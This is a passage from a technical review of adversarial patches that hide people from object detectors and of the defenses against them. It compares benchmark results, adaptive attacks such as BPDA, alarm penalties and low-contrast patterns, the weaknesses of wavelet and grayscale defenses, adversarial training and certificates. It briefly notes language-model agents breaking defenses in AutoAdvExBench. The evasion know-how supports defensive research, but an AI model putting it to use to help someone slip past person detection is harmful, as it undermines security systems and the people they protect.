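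| Diffusion patch | naturalistic | 71.23 | 71.42 (1%) | 84.59 (62%) | 72.16 (4%) | 74.01 (13%) | 72.08 (4%) | 81.32 (47%) |

The calculation only makes sense if the averages cover the same object detectors. The clean average covers all 11, and Zheng and colleagues trained each of these five kinds of patch against all 11, but they do not say which detectors this table's averages cover. The defended scores suggest that the table also covers all 11. For NutNet, the five rows average 76.47, close to its overall score of 76.53, and for SAC the two figures are 60.96 and 60.88.

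The undefended scores are less consistent. Zheng and colleagues report an overall undefended average of 30.74, but the five scores in the table add up to 259.58, so the eight attacks would average at least 32.4 even if the other three had reduced AP to zero. The 30.74 average may leave out the naturalistic patches. The undefended score for GAN patches at least has some independent support. SAC marked almost none of these patches, so AP should be about the same with SAC as with no defense, and it is (73.47 and 73.48).

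The table shows that naturalistic patches are harder to defend against. Every defense except PAD recovers a smaller share against both naturalistic patches than against any of the others. NAPGuard recovers 76% against T-SEA but 13% against diffusion patches, and SAC recovers almost nothing against either naturalistic kind.

But for five of the six defenses, the final AP, which measures protection, is higher under both naturalistic patches than under any other patch in the table. The exception is NAPGuard, whose AP is lower under diffusion patches (74.01) than under T-SEA (79.21). Its AP is still lowest under TC-EGA, which does not look natural. So against any of the six defenses, an attacker who only wanted to hide from the camera would do best to choose one of the five patches that doesn't look natural.

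SAC's results are the clearest evidence against the third premise. SAC detects T-SEA patches some of the time and GAN patches almost never. Yet in this benchmark, an undetected GAN patch is much less effective at hiding people from the object detector than a T-SEA patch is after SAC has tried to remove it.

DIFFender lowered AP by 5.97 points under GAN patches, and it lowers AP by 6.15 points on clean photographs. Its share is probably negative because it did little to these patches and damaged the rest of the picture about as much as usual.

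### How much strength a natural look costs

Without a defense, the naturalistic patches in the benchmark left AP between 27 and 40 points higher than the other three kinds. The papers that introduced these naturalistic patches report much stronger effects. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GAN patches left an average AP of 21.80 on the six object detectors they were made for, compared with 14.82 for the patch of Thys and colleagues on the same six. The diffusion patches of Lin and colleagues left an average AP of 21.09 on the nine object detectors they were made for, compared with 19.86 for the Thys patch. By these figures, making a patch look natural weakens its effect by between one and seven points of AP.

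Those comparisons favor the naturalistic patches, because both teams used a single Thys patch, trained on YOLOv2, throughout. Zheng and colleagues trained every kind of patch on the detector it would attack, which is a fairer way to measure how much looking natural weakens a patch.

Their GAN patches may also be weaker than an attacker could make them. Matching patches to detectors cannot explain the difference between an AP of about 22 and one of 73, because the GAN patches were matched in both tests. The tests used different photographs and reference boxes, and may have used patches of different sizes. Luck in training also plays some part, but far too small a part to explain the gap. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) reports an average AP of 14.95 for three GAN patches with different starting points, while the main paper reports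 8.67 for its single best patch.

So the benchmark shows only that an undetected naturalistic patch can be fairly weak. The third premise held for the diffusion patch that SAC missed in Lin and colleagues' test.

### The effect of covering part of a person

Any patch on a person's chest hides visual information the object detector could have used. To measure how much harm the adversarial pattern itself does, researchers need a control patch of the same size with no adversarial pattern.

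Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, use a gray square as a control. They put it on each person and keep only the photographs in which the model still finds the person. Their conditional attack success rate is the share of those photographs in which the adversarial patch makes the model fail.

Suppose a model misses 25 of 100 people when they wear a gray square, and misses 70, including the same 25, when they wear an adversarial patch. The raw success rate is 70%, but this includes 25 failures that any square would cause. Subtracting those failures gives 45%, but this counts the 25 people as if the pattern had no effect on them, when they can't be used to test it because the model misses them even without the pattern. The conditional rate includes only the 75 people the model detects with the gray square. It misses 45 of them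 when they wear the patch, or 60%.

On this measure, unconstrained patches do far more than cover people. They made YOLO11s fail in 78.3% of the photographs that passed the gray test, usually by drawing no box. The lowest rate among the six object detectors was 18.2%, for YOLO-World. Liang and colleagues did not test naturalistic patches, but Hu and colleagues included a gray square, so their AP scores, with the clean score set at 100, allow a rough version of the same comparison.

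| Object detector | Gray square | GAN patch trained on this detector | Share of gray-square AP removed | GAN patches trained on one other detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLOv2 | 72.66 | 12.06 | 83% | 28.26–56.67 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.17 | 34.93 | 53% | 28.81–56.59 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.52 | 10.02 | 85% | 21.69–56.61 |
| YOLOv4 | 66.52 | 22.63 | 66% | 46.80–65.13 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.74 | 8.67 | 87% | 18.61–50.04 |
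| Faster R-CNN | 61.54 | 42.47 | 31% | 52.54–61.78 |

GAN patches clearly do more than cover people when they are trained on the detector they attack, but their advantage over a gray square can disappear against a different detector. The GAN patch trained on YOLOv3 left Faster R-CNN with an AP of 61.78, slightly above the 61.54 with a gray square.

The harmless picture that Lin and colleagues generated but did not optimize is an even better control. With this picture, AP averaged 66.21 across nine object detectors. On YOLOv4, AP was 63.55 with the harmless picture and 68.89 with the diffusion patch trained on YOLOv4-tiny. The harmless picture would therefore have hidden the attacker from YOLOv4 better than the patch, even though the patch was trained on a detector from the same family.

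Pavlitskaya and colleagues used a black square as a control in a harder setting, where one patch at a fixed place in the image has to suppress detections of everything around it. On a test set of only 45 images, person AP was 80.3 with no patch, 55.2 with the black square and 28.4 with a conventional patch. GAN-based patches left it between 32.0 and 46.0, which is 9 to 23 points lower than with the black square, compared with 27 points lower for the conventional patch. Averaged over all kinds of object, AP fell from 43.8 to 4.2 with the black square alone and to 4.4 with one of the GAN patches. Without the control, the drop with the GAN patch could be wrongly attributed to its pattern.

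The benchmark's published results don't include a test with plain squares, but the results with PAD, which paints over the patches it finds, are a rough substitute. With PAD, AP under diffusion patches was 84.59. A square painted exactly over each patch would presumably leave AP at least that high, because PAD misses some patches and covers parts of the scene it should leave alone. Covering that part of the scene therefore accounts for at most about 8 of the 21 AP points lost to diffusion patches. The pattern accounts for the rest, so even these fairly weak patches do more harm than blank squares would.

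This also affects the recovery shares. A perfect patch finder that paints over the patch still leaves part of the person covered, so it may not be able to bring AP back to 92.70. After retraining, NAPGuard leveled off near 86 on all five kinds of patch. With 86 as the ceiling, the shares for T-SEA, GAN patches and diffusion patches become:

- 86%, 62% and 19% for NAPGuard
- 75%, 77% and 90% for PAD
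- 25%, 0% and 1% for SAC

NAPGuard struggles with diffusion patches, and SAC struggles with both kinds of naturalistic patch, whichever ceiling is used. PAD appears weak against GAN patches only with the higher ceiling.

### Patch size and realistic scenes

The harm rises steeply with size. Hu and colleagues varied the scale of a GAN patch relative to the person and measured AP on YOLOv4-tiny:

| Patch scale | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
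|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Person AP | 95.04 | 74.60 | 36.82 | 17.27 | 5.92 | 1.64 |

Hu's team used a scale of 0.20 for most tests because it corresponds to about 30 by 40 cm on an average person, which fits on a T-shirt. At half that scale, the patch has only a small effect on the object detector. Larger patches also cover more of the person, and this test did not include a gray square at each size to separate the effect of covering from the effect of the pattern. Liang and colleagues' conditional rate also generally rose with patch size, which suggests that covering is not the whole explanation.

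Zheng and colleagues found that defenses located larger patches more accurately but protected people less well against them. Even when a defense marks a large patch perfectly, little of the person may remain visible for the object detector to use.

Defenses can also miss patches that take up few pixels. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tests PAD and NAPGuard on high-resolution driving photographs, where people are often small. PAD frequently missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes marked buildings behind pedestrians instead. NAPGuard's patch AP was about half its value on INRIA. The paper attributes both defenses' better results on INRIA to training on that dataset, but PAD needs no training, so this can't explain its results. The small size of the patches is a more likely reason that both defenses did worse on the driving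 photographs.

Digital tests can also exaggerate the harm by pasting patches in too cleanly. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues rendered patches onto photographs of real road signs, matching each sign's angle and lighting. With a patch 10 inches square, attacks on Faster R-CNN succeeded on 39.2% of signs, compared with 73.1% in a simple test with synthetic signs. Realistic lighting made more difference than realistic geometry. These patches were not naturalistic, but the same warning applies to naturalistic ones, because the main digital scores of Hu and colleagues come from patches that face the camera without simulated distortion.

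### Printed patches

Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 meters, under five levels of light and from many angles. They collected 540 frames, or 18 per patch if divided evenly. The patches became less effective with distance and in brighter light. The defenses did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. LGS and NAPGuard removed the patches well, but PAD did worse than in the digital tests because it mistook people for patches.

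The published results do not separate naturalistic patches from the others. A single average for the naturalistic patches would have been useful, though there were too few frames per patch for a reliable breakdown by distance, light and angle.

Other teams have printed naturalistic patches without testing a defense. Hu and colleagues filmed two people about two meters from the camera, one in a T-shirt with a GAN patch and the other in an ordinary shirt. YOLOv4-tiny detected the person in the ordinary shirt in every frame. It detected the person wearing the patch in 23.80% of frames in a laboratory and about 44% on a balcony. Lin and colleagues ran a similar test with diffusion patches and measured an AP of 23.33 indoors and 22.72 outdoors.

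These large effects show that naturalistic patches can work on cloth as well as on a screen. However, neither team filmed a T-shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog on it, so some of the drop in detection could come from wearing any large print. The effect also weakened when the wearer turned. In further outdoor tests by Hu's team, the camera detected the wearer in 50.5% of frames from the front and in 82.4% when the person turned.

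In those further tests, the patch lowered the detector's average confidence from about 0.9 to between 0.47 and 0.63. The threshold for drawing a box was 0.5, so many of the missed detections may have fallen just below it. An operator could recover some of them by lowering the threshold, without having to find the patch, but this would also produce more false boxes.

### The cost when nobody is attacking

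A defense runs on every photograph, and most photographs contain no patch. NutNet lowers AP on clean photographs by an average of 3.29 points, but the loss varies widely between object detectors. On YOLOv7, Zheng and colleagues found that NutNet reduced clean AP from 95.58 to 87.20. They also report a lower average AP under attack with NutNet (63.66) than with no defense (65.14).

Whether the gain on attacked photographs outweighs this loss on clean ones depends on how common patches are. This estimate assumes that a share p of photographs contains GAN patches and that AP averages evenly over photographs, which is only roughly true. NutNet gains 7.02 points on the attacked photographs and loses 3.29 on the rest, so it breaks even when 7.02p = 3.29(1 − p), or p ≈ 32%. Against T-SEA, where it gains 31.46 points, it breaks even at about 9%. NAPGuard loses only 0.02 points on clean photographs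 and gains 7.78 against GAN patches, so it breaks even at about 0.3%.

Few cameras will capture a GAN patch in a third of their photographs. By this measure, NAPGuard is a better choice than NutNet for an operator who expects only an occasional GAN patch, and even no defense might be better than NutNet. The calculation changes if missing one deliberate intruder matters more than missing many passers-by, as it would at the gate of a secure site.

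## Attackers who know the defense

In most of the tests so far, attackers trained the patch against an undefended object detector, so the defense had the advantage of facing a patch that wasn't designed to beat it. An adaptive attack removes this advantage because the attacker knows how the whole system works, including the defense, and designs the patch to beat all of it.

A patch is naturalistic if it looks natural and adaptive if it is designed to get past a particular defense. A dog print made by Hu and colleagues' method is naturalistic but not adaptive, since its training doesn't account for any defense. A murky gray pattern tuned to stay under a defense's threshold is adaptive but doesn't look natural. If f is the object detector, D the defense and x_P a photograph with patch P in it, an ordinary attacker lowers the score of f(x_P) and an adaptive attacker lowers the score of f(D(x_P)).

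### How to attack through a defense

Attackers train patches by computing how each pixel affects the detector's score. With a defense in place, they must multiply each patch pixel's effect on the defended image by that image's effect on the score. If the defense consists of smooth operations such as blurring, ordinary machine-learning software computes both effects, and the attack barely changes.

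Many defenses include a step that has no useful gradient. For example, LGS treats a block as suspicious when its average sharpness exceeds 0.1. It treats blocks at 0.13 and 0.14 the same way, so a tiny change to the pixels of either block doesn't change the result, and the gradient is zero. The attacker therefore can't use the gradient to work out how to get below 0.1, even though both blocks are close to it.

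Attackers usually get around a non-differentiable defense with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018. The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass, then replaces it with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. The crudest substitute, known as a straight-through approximation, is the identity function, which treats the defense as if it had returned the image unchanged.

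The identity function is a good substitute for a defense that changes the image only slightly. It is a more doubtful substitute for a defense that finds the patch and paints it gray. The attacker then computes how the gray pixels should change to fool the detector and makes those changes to the patch underneath, but gets no information about how to keep the patch from being painted over.

For that, the attacker can add a penalty on the alarm:

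L = L_detector + λ·L_alarm,

where L_detector is the score that the detector gives the person, L_alarm measures how strongly the defense reacts to the patch, and λ sets the balance. If λ is too small, the defense finds the patch. If it is too large, the patch slips through but no longer hides anyone. A serious attacker would try several values.

### Two early defenses that broke

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested LGS and the saliency-based defense Digital Watermarking on ImageNet classifiers. They first reproduced the developers' reported good results with an attack that ignored the defense, then adapted the attack to take the defense into account. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

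| Patch size in pixels | LGS, defense ignored | LGS, adaptive | Watermarking, defense ignored | Watermarking, adaptive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 42 × 42 | 78 | 14 | 56 | 13 |
| 52 × 52 | 75 | 5 | 49 | 8 |
| 60 × 60 | 71 | 3 | 45 | 5 |

The smallest of these patches covers about 2% of the image, and the attackers could place it only in a corner. Naseer and colleagues had claimed that LGS resists BPDA, but Chiang and colleagues broke it without BPDA. The windowing and thresholding steps in LGS have no gradient, but the step that darkens the image does, and that gradient was enough for the attack. Against Digital Watermarking, they used BPDA and treated the defense as the identity function in the backward pass, so this crude substitute can be enough even against a defense that masks parts of the image.

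Chiang and colleagues let the attacker compute a new patch for every photograph. Someone wearing a printed T-shirt has to use the same patch in every frame, which is harder. The result therefore shows that the two defenses offer no general protection, but it doesn't show how well a single printed patch would work against them.

### A defense based on wavelets

In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) designed their Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) with adaptive attackers in mind and attacked it in three ways. ASD looks for strong local variation in brightness at several scales.

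ASD converts the photograph to grayscale and applies the Haar wavelet transform, which splits it into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. For a block with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the transform calculates

- h = ½(b + d − a − c), the difference between right and left
- v = ½(c + d − a − b), the difference between bottom and top
- g = ½(a + d − b − c), the difference between the diagonals
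- A = ½(a + b + c + d), which is twice the average brightness.

The strength of the variation is √(h² + v² + g²). ASD averages this over neighboring blocks and flags places where the average exceeds 0.17. The A values form a picture half the size of the original. ASD repeats the calculation on that picture to catch coarser patterns, then once more on the picture that results. Because A doubles brightness at each level, the threshold doubles to 0.34 and then 0.68. ASD then blurs every flagged area.

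In the noisy chessboard from the LGS example, where pixels alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, h and v are 0 and g is −0.6, so ASD flags it. In the soft chessboard, where pixels alternate between 0.45 and 0.55, g is only −0.1, so ASD does not flag it. Unlike LGS, ASD does not rescale its measurements by the sharpest edge in the photograph, so these results would be the same in any scene.

Blurring can harm detection if it reaches the person's outline. ASD therefore runs the object detector on four versions of the photograph, one untouched and the others masked with one, two or three levels of wavelets, and merges the detected boxes. To hide a person, a patch has to work in all four versions. In the full system, this raised person AP under attack from 78.91 to 88.00 but made detection about two and a half times slower.

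Zhang and colleagues combined ASD with a Faster R-CNN that two of them and another researcher had already trained adversarially. That training used photographs in which every pixel could change by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. Such changes are too faint to see and cover the whole image, so the training did not involve patches.

### Staying below the threshold

The three adaptive attacks on ASD correspond roughly to the options above. The gradient attack computes gradients through the blurring. The penalty attack adds a term for the size of the wavelet coefficients. The low-contrast attack keeps every pixel of the patch between 0.415 and 0.585, a range as wide as the threshold of 0.17. The table gives person AP for each attack, using patches made with Thys and colleagues' method.

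| Attack | ASD alone | ASD with adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ready-made patch, defense ignored | 83.75 | 93.21 |
| Gradient attack | 71.68 | 90.04 |
| Penalty attack | 71.85 | 88.00 |
| Low-contrast attack | 58.78 | 92.71 |

The low-contrast patch did the most damage to ASD alone. No pattern within its contrast range can exceed the threshold at any of the three levels, so ASD cannot flag the inside of the patch. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patch's wavelet coefficients were smaller than those of ordinary parts of photographs.

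ASD measures contrast, so the attacker only had to lower the patch's contrast and didn't need an image generator. In this case at least, a natural look is neither necessary nor sufficient for evading the defense. A dog print with bright white fur against dark grass could look natural and still trigger ASD, while a flat gray smear that resembles nothing gets through.

### Why the two parts work better together

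AP for detecting people was 55.46 with adversarial training alone, 58.78 with ASD alone, and 88.00 in the worst case with both. Of the three attacks, the low-contrast one was the strongest against ASD alone but the weakest against the combination.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the two defenses handling different patterns. Adversarial training makes the detector resistant to faint patterns, so an attacker needs a strong one, and ASD finds strong patterns. Their measurements support this explanation. Patches trained against the adversarially trained detector had much larger wavelet coefficients than ordinary image pieces at all six scales they examined, while patches trained against the standard detector had larger coefficients at only five.

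The effect also appears with NAPGuard, the trained patch finder, so it is not specific to wavelets. Under adaptive attack, person AP was 47.00 when NAPGuard was used with a standard detector and 82.13 when it was used with the adversarially trained one. Again, neither defense did well alone. Adversarial training may force the attacker into patterns that are conspicuous by many measures, including wavelet amplitude.

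By contrast, adding SAC to adversarial training left AP unchanged at 55.46. Replacing the wavelets in ASD with a Fourier transform also brought AP back to about 55, because that transform does not record where in the image a pattern lies.

### What the bound proves

Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the division of labor. They prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, no level-i wavelet coefficient of the change exceeds 2^i·ε. From this they conclude that an attacker who keeps the coefficients small is "effectively restricted" to small pixel changes, which adversarial training covers.

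The conclusion does not follow. The proof shows that small pixel changes imply small coefficients, but the argument depends on the converse, that small coefficients imply small pixel changes.

The reverse is also false, as an example in the paper shows. If an area has uniform brightness, h, v and g are all 0, however bright it is. Painting a black area mid-gray changes every pixel by 0.5, about 16 times the 8/255 used in training, but doesn't change the coefficients except possibly at the border. The low-contrast patch is another counterexample, because on a black shirt it changes every pixel by at least 0.415 and still stays under every threshold.

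ASD can also miss color differences because it uses only a grayscale copy. With the usual conversion, pure red (1, 0, 0) and a medium green (0, 0.51, 0) both come out at about 0.30, so a red and green chessboard would be a nearly uniform gray in that copy. Lighting and ink would upset the match somewhat in a printed version, but the threshold tolerates some error. The penalty attack could in principle find such patterns, but Zhang and colleagues ran it with a single weight, λ = 1, so it is hard to know how thoroughly it searched.

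Even where the bound applies, ASD and the adversarial training leave a gap. On a plain surface, a change of up to 0.085 per pixel (about 22/255) cannot trigger ASD, but the adversarial training covers changes only up to 8/255. The mathematics does not cover patterns with changes between these two limits.

Yet the combination scored 92.71 against low-contrast patches, which fall into this gap. Perhaps a uniform shift in brightness does little harm, and the harm comes from the pattern on top of it. Here that pattern is less than three times as strong as the training noise, and adversarial training may well protect against patterns of that strength. That would make the result encouraging, but 88.00 is the lowest score from three particular attacks, and a fourth might lower it further.

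### Retests of older defenses

Zhang and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks against older defenses on a standard Faster R-CNN. The AdvTshirt patch covers more of the person than AdvPatch does. AdvTexture, the repeating pattern from earlier tests, here covers a computer-generated person's whole outfit.

| Defense | How the attack handles it | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
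| None | — | 36.99 | 8.93 | 0.21 |
| LGS | gradients through the defense | 24.76 | 3.51 | 3.91 |
| NAPGuard | penalty on the alarm | 47.00 | 10.86 | 2.17 |
| APE | gradients through the defense | 47.96 | 25.38 | 0.80 |
| SAC | BPDA with the identity | 57.72 | 35.53 | 0.25 |
| ASD | strongest of three attacks | 58.78 | 60.16 | 15.86 |
| Jedi | BPDA with the identity | 64.40 | 27.36 | 2.30 |

Against both patches, LGS did worse than no defense. It alters the photograph, and the attacker can use those alterations. This finding supports the result of Chiang and colleagues in a harder setting, where a single patch has to work on every photograph.

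NAPGuard's drop is the most striking. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, where attackers ignored the defense, Faster R-CNN with NAPGuard had an average person AP of 85.81. In this study, where attackers knew the defense, it had 47.00 against one patch and 10.86 against the other. The two studies used different photographs and patches, but those differences are hardly enough to explain the drop.

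Jedi scores best against AdvPatch, ahead of ASD, but the attack on it used the identity substitute, which gives the attacker no information about how to lower a patch's entropy and so escape the mask. The attack on NAPGuard did include a term for evading the defense. The scores in the table therefore depend on the attack as well as the defense, and a penalty on entropy might have lowered Jedi's. Part of Jedi's lead may still be real, because when Tarchoun and colleagues forced their patches' entropy down, the patches lost most of their strength.

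*PBCAT* reports almost the same scores for LGS (24.1), NAPGuard (47.0) and Jedi (64.4). This is not independent confirmation, because several people worked on both papers. (The text of *PBCAT* names SAC, at 57.1, as the best defense without adversarial training, although its own table has Jedi ahead.)

### Hidden gradients

Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on the defenses in their benchmark and concluded that some types hold up fairly well. PAD was largely unaffected, which they attribute to its use of Segment Anything, a complex model whose gradients are hard to use. DIFFender held up better than NutNet, and they credit the randomness of DIFFender's diffusion model. Attackers bypassed SAC easily and got past LGS by training the patch to be smoother.

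The results for PAD and DIFFender may overstate their robustness, because an attack can fail even when an effective patch exists. A defense that hides its gradients makes such patches harder to find but doesn't eliminate them. Researchers call this obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues warned about it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the paper that introduced BPDA.

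The PAD test adds to the worry because the patch was not optimized against PAD itself. Zheng and colleagues explain in their supplementary material that they neither computed nor approximated gradients through PAD. Instead, they required the patch to match its surroundings in content and image properties, the two things PAD compares. This is a sensible idea, but the attacker never learns during training whether PAD would flag the current patch, or by how much.

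Several stronger attacks are possible. Segment Anything is a neural network, so an attacker could compute gradients through most of it and use BPDA for the steps that select and combine regions. The attacker could also train a simpler network to imitate PAD's masks and attack that network instead. A third option is to make random changes to the patch and keep those that lower the score, which requires no gradients. At PAD's 32 seconds per image, 10,000 trials would take a little under four days on one machine, which is inconvenient but would not stop a determined attacker.

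Randomness doesn't protect a defense any better. Attackers already average over random positions, rotations and lighting when they train a patch, and they can average over the defense's random choices in the same way. Averaging over n runs shrinks the random part of the gradient by a factor of √n. DIFFender takes about 12 seconds per image, so ten runs for each of 1,000 training steps would take around 34 hours, not counting the time to compute gradients. Lin and colleagues have already passed gradients through a diffusion model to make their patches.

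Five of the attacks in the benchmark, including those on SAC, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, came from the papers that introduced the defenses. Developers have less reason than anyone else to find the most damaging attack on their own system. A defense that looks broken under one attack can look moderately useful under another. SAC was easy to bypass in Zheng and colleagues' test, but it still raised person AP from 36.99 to 57.72 in Zhang and colleagues' test, although the two tests also used different object detectors and photographs.

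Zheng and colleagues have a better argument for Jedi and Zmask. These defenses detect high entropy and unusually strong activations, and a patch that suppresses either one tends to become a weaker attack. Such a defense could be hard to evade even if attackers had its gradients. This is a good reason for a defense to hold, but it needs testing for each defense, because an attacker may find a pattern that stays strong without the property the defense detects. The low-contrast patch did this only against ASD.

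PAD can also fail without any adaptive attack. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* tested it with patches trained on an undefended YOLOv2. On one set of high-resolution driving photographs, the attack success rate rose from 38.37% without PAD to 50.68% with it. On the INRIA photographs, PAD lowered the rate only from 23.25% to 18.02%. An operator gains little from resistance to adaptive attacks if the defense already fails against ready-made patches on small, distant people.

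An attack gives only an upper limit on a defense's worst-case score, and a later attack may lower that limit. For this reason, Chiang and colleagues turned to certificates, which give a lower limit.

Designing a good adaptive attack also takes expert labor, which has probably protected some defenses, but AI agents may weaken that protection. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break defenses against adversarial examples without human help. Its agent broke 75% of the exercises written for students but only 13% of real defenses. A stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defenses. The benchmark covers adversarial examples in general, and its figures date from March 2025. Models have become much better at programming since then, so today's rates are likely to be higher.

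### Natural looks and adaptive attacks combined

An attacker can try to make a patch that both looks natural and defeats the defense. With Hu and colleagues' method, the attacker would only need to put the defense between the patched image and the detector, then search for the latent vector z that gives the lowest score for the whole system. Zhang and colleagues did not do this when they tested ASD on naturalistic patches. They took five finished GAN patches and measured a person AP between 89.62 and 92.67 with ASD and adversarial training. Those patches were made without knowledge of ASD, and judging by the labels, only one of the five was trained on Faster R-CNN. The paper gives no undefended score for them, so it is unclear how much they would have reduced detection without the defense.

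The "legitimate adversarial patches" (LAP) of Tan, Ji and colleagues (2021) do not appear to have been trained against a patch finder, although the paper's title refers to evading "human eyes and detection models." *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a two-stage method. The attacker prepares an initial patch, then trains it to deceive the object detector while keeping it visually coherent. The description mentions no patch finder, and the "detection models" are object detectors. Zheng and colleagues later ran nine defenses against these patches to see how they cope with unusual shapes. Person AP ranged from 54.2 with SAC to 85.28 with PAD, but that test was not adaptive either.

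Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, come closer. They set out to slip past a network that flags attacked images, and they reasoned that such a network has less to notice if the patch is small and its texture matches the photograph. Their attack minimizes

L_attack + λ₁·L_area + λ₂·L_texture,

where L_attack measures how well the object detector still does, L_area grows with the size of the patch, and L_texture grows as the patch departs from the original texture. The attacker builds the patch from several rectangles with softened edges and optimizes their shapes and positions along with their contents. In one example, a small patch of this kind made Faster R-CNN label a person as a teddy bear with 64% confidence.

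Zhu and colleagues report that their patches can resist the network that flags attacked images. The patches are only loosely naturalistic, because they blend into one particular photograph instead of looking like an ordinary picture. They are also only loosely adaptive, because the formula has no term for the flagging network's output and uses size and texture as stand-ins. Zheng and colleagues' attack on PAD uses consistency with the surroundings in much the same way.

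*IAP* (2025) uses patches that are nearly invisible. The attackers made them on an undefended ResNet-50 classifier, without using any of the six defenses they later tested. Against SAC, the patches succeeded 100% of the time, while no other attack in the comparison exceeded 11.6%. SAC learned from conspicuous patches, so it is not surprising that it missed ones that hardly differ from the picture around them. But these were digital attacks on a classifier, and a printer or camera could easily lose such faint changes.

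The most informative case may be AdvCaT, an attack that covers a whole outfit in a camouflage pattern made from four camouflage colors, so the clothing looks like something a person might buy. It covers far more of the body than a chest patch, and most patch finders weren't built to detect something that large. Zhang and colleagues made adaptive versions for each defense they tested. The table compares them with AdvTexture, whose pattern has to repeat but doesn't have to resemble anything.

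| System on Faster R-CNN | AdvTexture | AdvCaT (camouflage) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No defense | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| NAPGuard | 2.17 | 0.43 |
| Jedi | 2.30 | 0.70 |
| LGS | 3.91 | 4.25 |
| ASD | 15.86 | 4.71 |
| Adversarial training | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| ASD with adversarial training | 70.08 | 54.64 |

Without adversarial training, both kinds of clothing make people almost undetectable. Against adversarial training alone, the camouflage is the weaker attack, as expected given its extra constraints. But it is the stronger attack on ASD, with or without adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues note that the four colors limit the pattern's wavelet amplitude, which is what ASD measures. So the natural look helped because this particular look happens to lower that amplitude. The camouflage is also the stronger attack on the combined system with two other object detectors, FCOS and YOLOv8.

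Although the AdvTexture attack was adaptive, its search only brought the combined system down to 70.08, which was not the worst case. An attacker who doesn't need the pattern to look natural could still use camouflage, which brought the system down to 54.64, so the best unrestricted pattern must do at least as well.

### Training the detector itself

Adversarial training does not need to find the patch, so there is no alarm for the attacker to avoid. The developer solves

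min over θ of E[max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)],

where θ stands for the detector's weights, δ is the change that an attacker makes to photograph x, y is the correct set of boxes, and L is the detector's error. The inner part looks for the most harmful change and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it. The difficulty lies in choosing which changes to train on. *IPG* warns that patches from the usual training methods tend to resemble one another, which leaves blind spots. Its own method works on small random samples of photographs and produced 25 patches in about 113 hours, compared with one in 49 hours for the usual method, though the patches were slightly weaker on average.

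PBCAT creates new changes throughout training instead of relying on a stock of finished patches:

1. Choose a square at random near the middle of each person or other object, with a side about 28% as long as the diagonal of the object's box. Half of the objects get no square.
2. Divide the square into 64 small tiles and compute how strongly the pixels in each tile affect the detector's error. Keep the 32 tiles with the strongest effect.
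3. Change the pixels in those tiles by up to 64/255, and every pixel in the photograph by up to 4/255, in the directions that increase the error.
4. Adjust the detector's weights to reduce the error on the altered photograph.

Training uses the same gradient calculation for the attack and the weight update, so it took 44 hours for Faster R-CNN, compared with 34 hours for an earlier method that uses only faint changes to the whole image.

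*PBCAT* reports a person AP of 77.6 under an adaptive AdvPatch attack, compared with 37.3 for the standard detector and 56.1 for the earlier method. Clean AP fell only from 96.2 to 95.4. The attack had full gradients, so it did not need BPDA or any guess about how the defense works. This makes the score more trustworthy than PAD's, although it is still only an upper limit on robustness.

The faint changes to the whole image were essential. Training on patches alone gave an AP of 35.4, no better than the standard detector. Adding the faint changes raised it to 72.8, and choosing the most sensitive tiles raised it further to 77.6. Larger training patches did not help beyond a point. Doubling the side of the square in a version with 16 tiles lowered AP from 78.3 to 63.4, perhaps because the patches then left too little of the object for the detector to learn from.

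The benefit also depends on the object detector. PBCAT raised AP under AdvPatch from 2.4 to 56.3 on DN-DETR, but only from 53.9 to 58.0 on FCOS, and the earlier method made FCOS worse. ASD with adversarial training did better than PBCAT against AdvPatch on Faster R-CNN (88.00), while PBCAT did slightly better against camouflage clothing (56.4 vs. 54.64).

*PBCAT* tests naturalistic patches only as a side experiment. Its supplementary results cover GAN patches made with Hu and colleagues' method and T-SEA patches, all trained on the standard Faster R-CNN. PBCAT raised person AP from 54.4 to 86.3 against the GAN patches and from 31.7 to 90.9 against T-SEA. Because the attackers did not train on the defended detector, these results are little evidence of how well PBCAT would hold up against a GAN patch designed to beat it.

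Measured against the standard detector's clean AP of 96.2, PBCAT restored 92% of the loss from T-SEA but only 76% of the loss from the GAN patches. Patch finders showed a similar gap in the earlier results, and missed patches could explain some of it. But PBCAT doesn't try to find patches, so at least part of the gap must have another cause. One likely cause is that the patch hides part of the person, which accounts for a larger share of the damage when the patch is weak.

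## Masking defenses with a proof

A certificate is a proof that the defended classifier gives one particular image the right label whatever patch the attacker adds, provided the patch is no larger than a stated size. The attacker may choose any position and any pixel values. In the notation used earlier, a patched image is x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ δ, where p marks the patch's region and δ holds its pixels. If D is the classifier together with its defense and y is the right label, the certificate is the statement

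D(x′) = y for every permitted region p and every δ.

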